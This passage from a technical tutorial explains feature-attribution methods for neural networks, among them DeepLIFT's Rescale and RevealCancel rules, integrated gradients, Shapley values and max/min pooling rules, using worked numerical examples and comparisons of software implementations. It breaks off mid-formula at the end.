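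Rescale and integrated gradients agree exactly for a single nonlinearity y = f(z) whose input z is a weighted sum. As the inputs xᵢ move in a straight line from their reference values to their actual values, z changes at a constant rate from z⁰ to its actual value, and the derivative of y with respect to xᵢ is wᵢf′(z). The average of this derivative along the line is wᵢ·Δy/Δz, which is the Rescale multiplier.

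A second layer breaks the agreement, because the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. Take

h = ReLU(x₁ − 1)

y = ReLU(h + x₂ − 1)

with reference (0, 0) and actual input (2, 1). The outer total goes from −1 to 1 and y goes from 0 to 1, so the outer multiplier is ½. Both h and x₂ rise from 0 to 1, so each gets 0.5, and h passes all of its credit to x₁. Rescale's scores are 0.5 and 0.5.

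For integrated gradients, the inputs move along (2t, t). The outer ReLU turns on at t = 2/3, and from then on y has slope 1 in both inputs. Over that last third of the line, x₁ rises by 2/3 and x₂ by 1/3, and these are their scores. The scores differ because h stays at 0 for the first half of the line and then rises twice as fast as x₂, which means it accounts for more of the rise in y once the outer ReLU is on. Rescale uses only the endpoints of h, which match those of x₂, so it gives each input 0.5. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since the Shapley values here are also 0.5 and 0.5.

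If every nonlinearity is smooth at the reference, the gap closes as the input approaches the reference, because each secant slope approaches a derivative, and the chain rule is exact for derivatives. Sarpong and Commey say that the two methods coincide in this limit under restricted assumptions, and advise treating them as distinct otherwise. Ancona and colleagues found them highly correlated in most of their tests, but not on a recurrent network that multiplies values together.

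### Which output to explain

A classifier with two classes often ends in a sigmoid, which turns a total called the logit into a probability. The scores can change a great deal depending on whether we explain the logit or the probability.

In their 2016 account of DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues use the example σ(x₁ + x₂) with a reference of (0, 0). At (100, 0), the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and x₁ gets a score of 0.5. At (100, 100), the probability is still almost 1, so the two inputs split the same rise and get 0.25 each. The score of x₁ halves, although x₁ adds 100 to the logit in both cases.

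Completeness causes this. The probability can rise by at most 0.5 from this reference, so each additional piece of evidence reduces the scores of the others. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore compute scores for the logit, where x₁ gets 100 both times. Koenen and Wright's software does the same by default, ignoring the last activation function.

The log-probability that Liang and colleagues explain also has a ceiling, at 0. In the sigmoid example, it rises from −0.69 to almost 0, so x₁ would get 0.69 on its own and 0.35 alongside x₂.

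With more than two classes, the last step is usually a softmax, which turns the logits y₁, …, yₙ into probabilities that sum to 1:

pᵢ = e^(yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ)

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. An input that raises all the logits by 5 therefore has no effect on the prediction, yet it gets a score of 5 for every class. To correct for this, Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the input's average contribution across classes:

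C′(x→yᵢ) = C(x→yᵢ) − (1/n) Σⱼ C(x→yⱼ)

The input that raised every logit by 5 now scores 0. An input that contributes 6, 5 and 1 to three logits has an average contribution of 4, so its corrected scores are 2, 1 and −3. The 2016 paper gets the same result by averaging each input's weights into the logits and subtracting that average from each of them, which a programmer can do once for the whole model.

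The correction doesn't affect comparisons between two classes, because the average cancels. It does have a weakness, which is that the average counts every class equally. Suppose the third class has almost no chance in either run. The prediction then depends on the contest between the first two, where the input gives the first class an advantage of 6 − 5 = 1. The corrected score of 2 is larger because it includes the advantage over a class that was never in contention. (A softmax in the middle of a network can't simply be skipped, and needs a rule of its own.)

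### Where the rule breaks

Using one factor for every input causes trouble when the inputs push a unit in opposite directions. Shrikumar and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that computes the minimum of two numbers:

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

If i₁ is larger, the ReLU outputs the excess, and subtracting it leaves i₂. If i₂ is larger, the ReLU is off and the output is i₁. With reference (0, 0) and actual input (5, 3), the contributions work out as follows:

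1. The total i₁ − i₂ rises from 0 to 2. By the Linear rule, i₁ contributes 5 and i₂ contributes −3.
2. The ReLU's output also rises from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1, and the contributions to it are still 5 and −3.
3. The final step subtracts the ReLU's output from i₁. So i₁ gets 5 directly and −5 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, while i₂ gets 3.

The scores of 0 and 3 are complete, but Shrikumar and colleagues call the calculation misleading. The −3 in the second step depends on i₁. If i₁ had stayed at 0, the total would have been −3 and the ReLU would have stayed at 0, so i₂ would have had no effect on it.

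Integrated gradients must give the same scores because this network has only one layer of nonlinearity. The argument that i₂ is the bottleneck therefore supports Rescale here too. The Shapley values are 1.5 each, and DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, reproduces them by treating the +5 and the −3 as separate players.

Rescale also shares integrated gradients' jump near a tie, which is harder to defend.

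| Actual input | i₁ − i₂ | ReLU multiplier | Scores for i₁, i₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4.99) | 0.01 | 1 | 0, 4.99 |
| (5, 5) | 0 | fallback | 5, 0 (if ReLU's slope at zero counts as 0) |
| (5, 5.01) | −0.01 | 0 | 5, 0 |

Between the first row and the last, i₂ rises by 0.02 and the minimum rises by 0.01, but all the credit moves from i₂ to i₁. When i₁ and i₂ are equal, the credit again depends on the convention for ReLU's slope at zero.

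Using differences from reference removed the jump in the thresholding example, but the jump in min has a different cause. The reference (0, 0) puts the ReLU's total at its kink, so the secant slope is 1 for any positive total and 0 for any negative one. If the reference is (4, 0), the ReLU's reference total is 4 and the jump disappears. The scores are then 0 and 4.99 at (5, 4.99), and about 0.002 and 4.998 at (5, 5.01).

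In a network without biases, an all-zero reference gives every ReLU a reference input of zero, the point where its slope changes abruptly. Rescale reduces to gradient × input under the same conditions, so its attributions jump wherever those of gradient × input do.

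## The RevealCancel rule

The Rescale rule multiplies every term in a unit's total by the same factor, which is why it gives i₁ no credit for min(5, 3). Shrikumar and colleagues propose a second rule, RevealCancel, that uses one factor for the terms that raised the total and another for the terms that lowered it.

### Two players in one unit

Suppose a unit computes y = f(z), where z = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. Each input changes the total by wᵢΔxᵢ. RevealCancel adds up the positive changes and the negative changes separately:

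Δz⁺ = the sum of all terms wᵢΔxᵢ that are above zero

Δz⁻ = the sum of all terms wᵢΔxᵢ that are below zero

Together they make up Δz. The rule then divides the output's change into two matching parts:

Δy⁺ = ½ [ f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰) ] + ½ [ f(z⁰ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁻) ]

Δy⁻ = ½ [ f(z⁰ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰) ] + ½ [ f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) ]

The multipliers are m⁺ = Δy⁺/Δz⁺ and m⁻ = Δy⁻/Δz⁻. An input that raised the total contributes wᵢΔxᵢ · m⁺, and an input that lowered it contributes wᵢΔxᵢ · m⁻.

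These formulas are the Shapley values of a game with two players, Δz⁺ and Δz⁻. The game has four outcomes: f(z⁰) with neither player present, f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) with only the first, f(z⁰ + Δz⁻) with only the second, and f(z) with both. In each formula, the first bracket is the player's effect when it is added first, and the second is its effect when it is added second. Adding the two formulas cancels the single-player outcomes and leaves f(z) − f(z⁰), so completeness holds.

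In the previous section's example, a ReLU's total moved from −2 to 6 because x₁ added 10 and x₂ subtracted 2. The output is ReLU(−2) = 0 with neither change, ReLU(8) = 8 with only x₁'s change, ReLU(−4) = 0 with only x₂'s change, and ReLU(6) = 6 with both. Adding the 10 raises the output by 8 if done first and by 6 if done second, so x₁ gets the average, 7. Subtracting the 2 has no effect if done first and lowers the output by 2 if done second, so x₂ gets −1. Rescale gave them 7.5 and −1.5.

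The two rules agree whenever f is linear from z⁰ + Δz⁻ to z⁰ + Δz⁺. This interval always includes the reference total and the actual total. When large positive and negative terms cancel, the interval can be much wider than the gap between the two totals, and the rules can then differ greatly.

### min(5, 3), step by step

The minimum of i₁ and i₂ is i₁ − h, where h = ReLU(z) and z = i₁ − i₂. The reference is (0, 0) and the input is (5, 3).

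1. In the forward pass, z rises from 0 to 2, h rises from 0 to 2, and the output rises from 0 to 3.
2. i₁ raises z by 5 and i₂ lowers it by 3, so Δz⁺ = 5 and Δz⁻ = −3.
3. The four outcomes are ReLU(0) = 0, ReLU(5) = 5, ReLU(−3) = 0 and ReLU(2) = 2.
4. Averaging over the two orders gives Δh⁺ = ½(5 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 3.5 and Δh⁻ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 5) = −1.5. They add up to 2, as they should.
5. The multipliers are m⁺ = 3.5/5 = 0.7 and m⁻ = (−1.5)/(−3) = 0.5.
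6. The contributions to h are 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 for i₁ and −3 × 0.5 = −1.5 for i₂.
7. The final step subtracts h from i₁. So i₁ gets 5 directly and −3.5 through h, for a total of 1.5, and i₂ gets 1.5 through h.

RevealCancel gives (1.5, 1.5), whereas Rescale gives (0, 3). The results differ because step 4 includes the order in which the −3 is added first and has no effect.

For any two positive inputs, the same steps give each input half of the minimum. These are the exact Shapley values. One input raises z and the other lowers it, so the two players are i₁ and i₂. The rest of the network is linear, and Shapley values preserve linear combinations.

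RevealCancel also removes the jump near a tie. It gives each input 2.495 at (5, 4.99) and 2.5 at (5, 5.01). At (5, 5) it gives each input 2.5 and needs no convention for ReLU's slope at zero, because it divides by 5 and −5 separately rather than by their sum, which is zero.

### Parts that cancel exactly

If i₂ is the larger input, the calculation needs one more ingredient. For min(3, 5), z falls from 0 to −2 and h stays at 0. The formulas still give h two parts:

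Δh⁺ = ½(3 − 0) + ½(0 − 0) = 1.5

Δh⁻ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(0 − 3) = −1.5

The two parts of h's difference cancel, leaving zero, and the next linear step has to pass credit through h.

DeepLIFT's Linear rule normally uses the sign of wΔh to decide where the positive and negative parts of h go. If wΔh is positive, both parts count towards the positive part of the next unit's total, and if it is negative, both count towards the negative part. When Δh is zero, wΔh has no sign, so this test doesn't place either part. A multiplier of zero would satisfy completeness, because the credit passing through h sums to zero, but i₁ would then keep its direct contribution of 3 and i₂ would get nothing.

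Shrikumar and colleagues therefore connect each part of h to both sides of the next unit, with a multiplier of 0.5w to each. In the minimum, w is −1 and the next unit is the output itself, so the two multipliers of −0.5 add up to −1. The positive part of h contributes −1.5 to i₁, for a total of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the negative part contributes 1.5 to i₂. Without this provision, RevealCancel would split the minimum equally only when i₁ was the larger input.

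The provision itself introduces a jump in deeper networks. Let h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) feed a second ReLU, y = ReLU(h + x₃ − x₄), with x₃ = 4, x₄ = 2 and a reference of all zeros.

| x₁, x₂ | h | Multiplier from h to y | Scores for x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5.01 | 0 | 0.625 | 1.56, −1.56 |
| 5, 4.99 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 1.88, −1.87 |

The second ReLU has a multiplier of about 0.75 for its positive part and 0.5 for its negative part. When h is 0, its parts get the average of the two multipliers. When h rises to 0.01, all of h goes into the positive part and gets the 0.75 multiplier. The output changes by only 0.01, but each score changes by about 0.3. The exact Shapley values would change only slightly.

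### Inputs on the same side share in proportion

RevealCancel always has two players, regardless of how many inputs a unit has. The inputs with positive terms form one player, and those with negative terms form the other. The inputs within each player split its credit in proportion to the size of their terms. For example, when the inputs to ReLU(a + b − c) change from a reference of (0, 0, 0) to (4, 1, 4), the positive part is 5, the negative part is −4, and the output rises from 0 to 1.

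| Method | a | b | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 4 | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| RevealCancel | 2.4 | 0.6 | −2 | 1 |
| Exact Shapley value | 2.33 | 0.83 | −2.17 | 1 |

RevealCancel assigns the positive part a contribution of ½(5) + ½(1) = 3, which it splits between a and b in a ratio of four to one. It assigns the negative part ½(0) + ½(1 − 5) = −2.

The exact Shapley calculation adds a and b separately. If c is added first, adding a alone only brings the total back to zero, and the output rises only once b is added too. In that case b matters as much as a, so its Shapley value is more than a quarter of a's. RevealCancel misses this because it always adds a and b together, but its values are still much closer to the exact ones than Rescale's are.

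If every input pushes in the same direction, one of the two players is missing and RevealCancel reduces to Rescale. This can happen even with the minimum. In the earlier example with reference (4, 0) and actual input (3, 5), the Shapley values are −0.5 and 3.5. The first input falls by 1 and the second rises by 5, so both lower i₁ − i₂. RevealCancel pools them and gives −0.33 and 3.33, the same as integrated gradients. RevealCancel's equal split of the minimum therefore depends on the reference. The saturation example with inputs of 3 and 1 keeps its split of 0.75 and 0.25 for the same reason, since both inputs push the same way.

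Pooling keeps computation small. The exact Shapley values of a unit with 100 inputs depend on 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of actual and reference values, whereas RevealCancel needs four values of f, two of which the two forward passes already compute.

### Credit for an output that never moved

Shrikumar and colleagues also describe a situation in which they would prefer Rescale. A ReLU with a negative bias stays off until its input passes a threshold, and changes below that threshold may be nothing but noise. Take y = ReLU(x − 4), where x is 0 in the reference. In the actual run, some inputs add 5 to x and others subtract 5. The ReLU's total is −4 both times, and the output is 0 both times. RevealCancel gives

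Δy⁺ = ½ [ ReLU(1) − ReLU(−4) ] + ½ [ ReLU(−4) − ReLU(−9) ] = 0.5

Δy⁻ = ½ [ ReLU(−9) − ReLU(−4) ] + ½ [ ReLU(−4) − ReLU(1) ] = −0.5

Rescale falls back on the slope at −4, which is zero, so it assigns no credit. If the two parts were +3 and −3, RevealCancel would also assign zero, because a rise of 3 doesn't reach the threshold. The false credit appears only when one of the parts is large enough to cross the threshold alone.

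The formula treats noise the same way as a signal that other inputs suppressed. In min(3, 5), the ReLU's output also stayed at zero, and the credit of +1.5 and −1.5 that passed through it produced the equal split. Such credit either is an error or reveals a suppressed signal, depending on what the inputs represent.

The two scores can be far larger than the change in output they explain. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a GELU unit with weights of 50 and −51. Both inputs go from a reference value of 1 to 2, so the weighted sum goes from −1 to −2 and the output rises from −0.16 to −0.05. RevealCancel gives the inputs scores of 24.56 and −24.44. These are large because raising only the first input would bring the output to 49.

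Rescale gives −5.66 and 5.77 for the same unit, which are smaller but harder to interpret. GELU approaches zero as its total becomes very negative, so lowering the total from −1 can raise the output by at most 0.16, far less than 5.77. RevealCancel can't produce a score like that for a single input on one side, because it averages changes that f can make. Dejl and colleagues consider this a safeguard against what they call attribution score explosion.

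### The 2017 experiments

Shrikumar and colleagues first tested the rule on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Their network had two convolutional layers followed by a dense layer, and it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. They used an all-black image as the reference, which matches the background of the digits.

The task was to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6, by erasing pixels. Each pixel was ranked by its score for the original digit minus its score for the target digit. The pixels with the largest positive differences were erased, up to 157 of them, or 20% of the image. Success was measured by how far the erasure shifted the network's log-odds from the original digit towards the target.

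On 1,000 test images, RevealCancel produced larger shifts than the other backward methods, including gradient × input and integrated gradients. Replacing it with Rescale on various layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients gave similar results with 5 and 10 steps, so a coarse approximation of the integral doesn't seem to explain its lower performance. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during backpropagation, did poorly. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that identifying which pixels count against a digit requires those negative values.

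This is evidence for the rule, but the task favors it. Erasing a pixel sets it to black, its reference value, so the test measures the effect of resetting a group of inputs. RevealCancel similarly estimates the effect of switching groups of terms between their reference and actual values. The task only removes strokes, so it doesn't test whether a method can find where adding a stroke would change the answer.

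The second experiment used simulated DNA. Some proteins regulate genes by attaching to short DNA patterns called motifs, and biologists use attribution to find the motifs that a trained network has learned. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of the motifs for two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither.

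They trained one network with two convolutional layers and a dense layer to predict whether each sequence contained both motifs, whether it contained GATA1, and whether it contained TAL1. The reference assigned every position the background frequencies of the four letters, which were 0.3 each for A and T and 0.2 each for C and G. For each test sequence, they took the five best matches to each motif and compared each match's total score with its strength.

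A good method should give TAL1 matches high scores on the TAL1 question and low scores on the GATA1 question, with higher scores for stronger matches. On the question about both motifs, it should give each motif a higher score when the other is present. This question resembles the minimum because the answer is yes only if both motifs are present.

| Method | Result on the DNA task |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Scores jumped suddenly at a certain match strength and barely rose after that. It sometimes missed TAL1 on the question about both motifs. |
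| Guided backpropagation × input | It never missed TAL1 on that question, but it also credited TAL1 on the GATA1 question and didn't show that the motifs worked together. |
| Integrated gradients | It sometimes missed TAL1 on the question about both motifs. |
| Rescale on all layers | It sometimes missed TAL1 on the question about both motifs. |
| RevealCancel on all layers | It never missed TAL1 on that question, but its scores were noisier than those of the mixed version. |
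| RevealCancel on the dense layer, Rescale on the convolutions | It never missed TAL1 on that question, and its scores were less noisy. |

Here, a miss is a strong TAL1 match with a total score of zero or less in a sequence that contained both motifs. The sudden jump under gradient × input is the thresholding problem from the first section, and it can give weak matches too much credit. One example sequence contained CAGTTG by chance, which differs from TAL1's pattern, CAGATG, by one letter.

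Shrikumar and colleagues settled on a mixture for the reason shown in the last two rows of the table. They suggest that the convolutional layers act as motif detectors. If a detector stays off, its input may be only noise, and no credit should pass through it. RevealCancel can still give credit to a stretch of random letters if the letters that fit the motif would have turned the detector on by themselves. This is the ReLU(x − 4) problem, and Rescale avoids it by giving no credit through a detector that is off in both runs.

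The dense layer, by contrast, combines the evidence from the detectors. A unit that is off here may well have received a real signal that another input cancelled, so RevealCancel makes sense for this layer. DeepLIFT's code library uses this mixture by default for genomics, but its MNIST example uses RevealCancel on every layer.

The explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't test it directly because nobody had labelled individual detectors as noisy or meaningful. The simulation also separates signal from noise clearly, by placing short motifs on a random background. It is less clear that a silent early unit contains only noise in a network for photographs, and on MNIST, RevealCancel gave better results even when applied to the convolutional layers.

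RevealCancel's scores for the motifs also fell into tiers. If a sequence contained several copies of TAL1, the copies shared the credit for the motif's presence, so each got a lower score than a single copy would have. A low score for one copy therefore doesn't mean that the network detected it only weakly.

### Later evidence

Dejl and colleagues examine RevealCancel on a small part of a network that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die within 30 days. The patient is 89, has a blood oxygen level of 94%, and came to the hospital for a planned admission. One hidden unit raises the predicted risk when oxygen is low. For this patient, oxygen adds 0.42 to the unit's total, age subtracts 0.36 and the planned admission subtracts 0.20, so the unit stays off. A second unit, which lowers the predicted risk, responds only to age and planned admission.

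| Method | Oxygen | Age | Planned admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 0 | 0.54 | −0.60 |
| RevealCancel | 0.21 | 0.18 | −0.46 |
| Shapley value, estimated by sampling | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.40 |
| Shapley value, exact for these weights | 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.43 |

Rescale attributes nothing to low oxygen. RevealCancel is within about 0.03 of the exact Shapley value for every input. The error comes from pooling age and admission in the first unit.

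Dejl and colleagues nevertheless say that RevealCancel underestimates the effect of oxygen. Their proposed property, local conflict awareness, requires an input's score to be at least as large as the effect that other inputs cancelled. Oxygen would have added 0.42 without the other two inputs, so under this property it should get at least 0.42. RevealCancel gives it half of that because oxygen has its full effect in one order and none in the other. Every Shapley value averages over orders, so this is an objection to the Shapley value as a standard. Dejl and colleagues' method, CAFE (Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations), gives oxygen the full 0.42 at its most sensitive setting.

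They also use a network whose output is 1 when two binary inputs match and 0 otherwise:

y = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

When both inputs change from 0 to 1, the output stays at 1. In the first ReLU, RevealCancel credits x₁ with 0.5 and x₂ with −0.5, and in the second it does the reverse, so both final scores are zero. Completeness and symmetry require these zeros, because the output hasn't changed and the inputs are interchangeable. Dejl and colleagues count the result as a failure to reveal the conflict between the inputs. CAFE shows the conflict by reporting two numbers for each input, here +1 and −1, instead of a single score.

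It is unclear how often cancellation matters in practice. In the dense networks that Dejl and colleagues trained or downloaded for tabular data, an average of 49% of units were inactive despite having nonzero inputs, with a range of 31% to 80%. The average in their transformers was 30%. These figures are a loose measure of cancellation, since they include units whose inputs all pushed them down.

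Their benchmarks compare CAFE with nine other methods, but not with RevealCancel. The only implementation they knew of required TensorFlow 1, an old version of Google's deep-learning library. Koenen and Wright offer the rule in their R software, although the default is Rescale. Captum, DeepExplain and DeepSHAP, all common implementations of DeepLIFT, don't support RevealCancel.

RevealCancel is hard to add to software that overrides slopes during backpropagation, because that method passes back only one number per unit. RevealCancel needs two, and the sign of each input's term determines which one applies. Implementing it therefore requires changing the linear layers as well as the nonlinear ones.

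## Rules for max and min units

The last two sections described how to build the minimum of two numbers from ReLUs and pass credit through each component. Many networks instead compute a maximum or minimum in a single unit. Image networks often use *max pooling*, which slides a small window over a grid of detector responses and keeps the largest in each window. A *maxout* unit computes several weighted sums of the same inputs and outputs the largest. Programs also compare two values directly, or cap a value at a fixed limit.

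At any one point, a single input determines the output of such a unit. The difficulty is that one input may be the largest in the reference and another in the actual run. Two cases with y = max(a, b) illustrate this:

- Case (i): a stays at 3 while b falls from 5 to 1, so y falls from 5 to 3.
- Case (ii): a rises from 1 to 6 while b falls from 4 to 2, so y rises from 4 to 6.

In case (i), the only sensible attribution gives b the whole change of −2, because a did not change. The attribution in case (ii) is debatable because both inputs changed.

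### Winner-takes-all

The gradient of a maximum is 1 for the largest input and 0 for the rest. Ordinary backpropagation therefore assigns the entire contribution to the largest actual input, and that contribution equals the input's difference from reference. In case (i) the largest input is a, whose difference is 0, so both inputs score 0 although the output fell by 2. In case (ii) a scores 5, although the output rose by only 2.

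The total is correct if the winner was also the largest input in the reference, or tied for largest, because its difference from the reference then equals the output's difference. Ties in the reference are common. On an all-black image, a convolutional detector gives the same response everywhere except near the edges, so the inputs to a pooling window usually have the same reference value. Errors appear when the reference varies within the window, as it does for a blurred photograph or a shuffled DNA sequence.

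LRP avoids the problem by dividing the output's value instead of its change. The winning input receives all of the unit's relevance, LRP's term for credit. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), a paper on predicting how long equipment will keep working, refines this rule for max pooling over time by splitting the relevance equally among tied time steps. Two inputs of 5 would each get half, but if one of them were 5.01, it would get all of the relevance.

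### The 2016 indicator rule

In their 2016 account of DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues give the winner the output's difference instead of its own:

m(x→y) = Δy/Δx if x is the largest actual input, and 0 otherwise

This corrects the total when a single input is largest. If two inputs tie, each gets all of Δy, so it is counted twice. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that a program can use the gradient instead of testing which input is largest. This avoids the double counting as long as the gradients for the tied inputs add up to 1.

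In case (ii), the rule attributes the whole rise of 2 to *a*, with a multiplier of 2/5 = 0.4. The rule fails in case (i). Since *a* is the winner, it should contribute −2, but that requires an undefined multiplier of −2/0, and the input that caused the fall is assigned no contribution.

The problem remains if a changes slightly. Suppose a rises from 3 to 3.01, so that y falls by 1.99 and a's multiplier is −1.99/0.01 = −199. If a is itself a difference u − v, where u rose by 10.01 and v by 10, then u gets a score of about −1,992 and v gets 1,990. These scores add up to −1.99, so they would pass a completeness check.

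The DNA experiment in the same paper couldn't have exposed this flaw. The network pooled over windows of 50 positions, and the reference gave every position in a window the same value, so the largest input's difference from its reference always equaled the output's difference, and the multiplier was always 1.

### Averaging slopes along the path

For maxout units, the 2016 paper uses a different rule. A maxout unit computes

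y = maxᵢ (Σₓ wₓⁱ·x + bⁱ)

As the inputs move in a straight line from reference to actual values, one of these weighted sums is the largest for a while, then perhaps another. The rule cuts the line into segments wherever the lead changes. If l(s) is the fraction of the line in segment s, and wₓ(s) is the weight of input x in the sum that leads there, then

m(x→y) = Σₛ l(s)·wₓ(s)

Take y = max(x₁ + x₂, 3x₁ − 2), with reference (0, 0) and actual input (2, 1). At a fraction t of the way from the reference to the input, the two arguments of the max are 3t and 6t − 2. The first is larger until t = 2/3, and the second is larger after that.

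- The multiplier of x₁ is ⅔·1 + ⅓·3 = 5/3, so x₁ contributes 3.33.
- The multiplier of x₂ is ⅔·1 + ⅓·0 = 2/3, so x₂ contributes 0.67.

They add up to 4, which is how much y rose. The Shapley values are 3.5 and 0.5.

The rule also works for a plain maximum, where an input's multiplier is the fraction of the path on which it is the larger input. In case (i), b is larger for the first half, so it contributes ½ × (−4) = −2, and a contributes ½ × 0 = 0. In case (ii), the inputs cross after 3/7 of the path. Before the crossing, b is larger and the maximum falls by 0.86. After it, a is larger and the maximum rises by 2.86, so the scores are 2.86 for a and −0.86 for b.

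This rule averages slopes along a straight line, which is integrated gradients applied to one unit, so it has the same trouble with ties. It also takes more computation than the others because it requires finding every point on the line where a different input becomes the max or min.

### The cross-maximum rule

For max pooling, Captum uses a rule based on which input is largest in the reference run and which is largest in the actual run. Let y⁰ be the reference output, y the actual output, and M the larger of the two (the "cross maximum").

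- The winner on the actual input gets M − y⁰.
- The winner on the reference gets y − M.

If the output rose, M = y, so the first amount is the whole rise and the second is zero. If the output fell, M = y⁰, so the first amount is zero and the second is the whole fall. The two amounts add up to y − y⁰ in both cases, so the rule is complete. Each input's multiplier is its amount divided by its difference from reference.

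In case (i) the output fell and b set the output on the reference, so b gets −2 and a gets 0. In case (ii) the output rose and a set the output on the actual input, so a gets 2 and b gets 0.

The rule can't give credit to an unchanged input. There are three possibilities:

1. The output rose. The credit goes to the actual winner w, whose actual value is y. Its reference value was at most y⁰, because y⁰ was the maximum of the reference values. So w rose by at least y − y⁰, which is more than zero.
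2. The output fell. The credit goes to the reference winner r, whose reference value was y⁰. Its actual value is at most y, so it fell by at least y⁰ − y.
3. The output stayed the same. Nobody gets any credit.

The proof also shows that any input that receives credit moved in the same direction as the output and at least as far. Its multiplier is therefore above 0 and at most 1, so values like −199 cannot occur.

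However, the rule gives credit only for the net change. In case (ii), the fall of b gets no credit, although y would have fallen to 2 if a had not changed. In a more extreme case, a bright spot moves from one pixel of a pooling window to the next, so that a rises from 1 to 5 while b falls from 5 to 1. The maximum is 5 both times, so neither pixel gets any credit.

Ties in the reference also cause problems when the output falls. Suppose both inputs are 4 in the reference, and then a drops to 1 and b to 3, so the output falls from 4 to 3. Both inputs equal the maximum in the reference, but PyTorch's pooling routine reports the position of only one, so one input gets −1 and the other 0. The Shapley value is −0.5 for each.

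### The symmetric two-input rule

When a program takes the larger or smaller of two changing values directly, Captum gives each value its two-player Shapley value, the average of its effects when it changes first and when it changes second. According to a comment in Captum's code, the deep-network explainer in the SHAP library splits credit the same way.

For case (ii), the four values are max(1, 4) = 4, max(6, 4) = 6, max(1, 2) = 2 and max(6, 2) = 6. Changing a raises the maximum by 2 if a changes first and by 4 if a changes second, so its score is 3. Changing b lowers the maximum by 2 if b changes first and has no effect if b changes second, so its score is −1.

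RevealCancel gives a different answer if the network builds the same maximum as b + ReLU(a − b). The rise in a and the fall in b both increase a − b, so RevealCancel pools them and returns 2.86 and −0.86, the same as the path rule.

The table adds the moving bright spot as case (iii).

| Rule | Case (i): a, b | Case (ii): a, b | Case (iii): a, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the winner | 0, 0 | 5, 0 | 4, 0 |
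| 2016 indicator rule | −2, 0 (multiplier undefined) | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average slope along the path | 0, −2 | 2.86, −0.86 | 2, −2 |
| Cross-maximum | 0, −2 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Symmetric two-input | 0, −2 | 3, −1 | 2, −2 |
| Change in output | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Case (iii) raises the same question as RevealCancel and silent units did, namely whether to assign any credit. The scores of 2 and −2 show that the evidence moved, which matters if the aim is to find which parts of an image the network uses, but they also assign credit for an output that didn't change.

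The symmetric rule's scores change continuously with the inputs, like any Shapley values of a continuous function. Captum's code introduces a jump because it falls back on the gradient when an input's difference is zero, as it does for the Rescale rule. In case (i) this gives a a multiplier of 1, because the unit outputs a in the actual run. If a = u − v and both u and v rose by 10, their scores are 10 and −10. If a had risen by even a tiny amount, the symmetric formula would have given a multiplier of ½ and scores of about 5 and −5. The cross-maximum rule uses the same fallback, and the same tiny rise would drop its multiplier from 1 to 0.

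### One function, two answers

Captum applies one of these two rules, depending on how the programmer wrote the maximum. Suppose one value goes from 0 to 5 and another from 0 to 3.

- If the program compares two separate arrays element by element, Captum applies the symmetric rule. The scores are ½(5 − 3 + 5 − 0) = 3.5 and ½(5 − 5 + 3 − 0) = 1.5.
- If the program puts the two values in one array and takes the maximum over it (a *reduction*), Captum applies the cross-maximum rule. The first value wins and the output rose by 5, so the scores are 5 and 0.

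Both programs compute the same function on the same numbers, so the difference in their scores violates implementation invariance. A single unit is enough to produce this violation. A programmer who rewrites one line for speed could change the explanation without changing any prediction.

The split arose for practical reasons. For pooling, Captum uses a PyTorch routine that writes a value at the position of the maximum and zeros everywhere else, which suits a rule that credits only inputs that attain the maximum. The symmetric formula handles only two inputs, but a pooling window usually has more.

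Captum's 2026 code has a special rule for the maximum over an array but none for the minimum, so the ordinary gradient applies to the minimum. If a stays at 3 while b rises from 1 to 5, the minimum rises from 1 to 3, but the gradient goes to a, which didn't change, so both scores are 0. Since min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b), a programmer can get scores that add up to the change in the minimum by negating the array, taking the maximum and negating again.

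### Limits and caps

When one input to a max or min unit is a constant, there is no need to choose between rules. Only the other input can change, so the Rescale rule applies, as it does for ReLU.

If x rises from 2 to 10, the output of min(x, 6) rises from 2 to 6, so the multiplier is 4/8 = 0.5 and the contribution is 4. The gradient at x = 10 is zero because the output is capped there, so using the gradient would give x no credit. The same method works for clamping, which has both a lower and an upper limit. If x rises from −2 to 10 and is clamped between 0 and 6, the output rises by 6 and the multiplier is 6/12 = 0.5.

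Captum handles both situations this way. The symmetric rule would give the same scores, since a constant is an input whose difference from its reference is zero.

### Exact Shapley values for many inputs

Shapley values normally require a calculation for every subset of the inputs, but min and max are simple enough to have direct formulas. Assume that all n inputs have reference values of zero and actual values of zero or more.

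The minimum stays at zero until the last input switches to its actual value, and then jumps to its final level. Each input comes last in 1/n of the orders, so each one's Shapley value is

φᵢ = min(x₁, …, xₙ) / n

The sizes of the inputs don't matter beyond this. For inputs of 1 and 1,000, the minimum is 1 and each gets 0.5.

For the maximum, sort the inputs from smallest to largest, x₍₁₎ ≤ x₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎, and set x₍₀₎ = 0. The k-th smallest input gets

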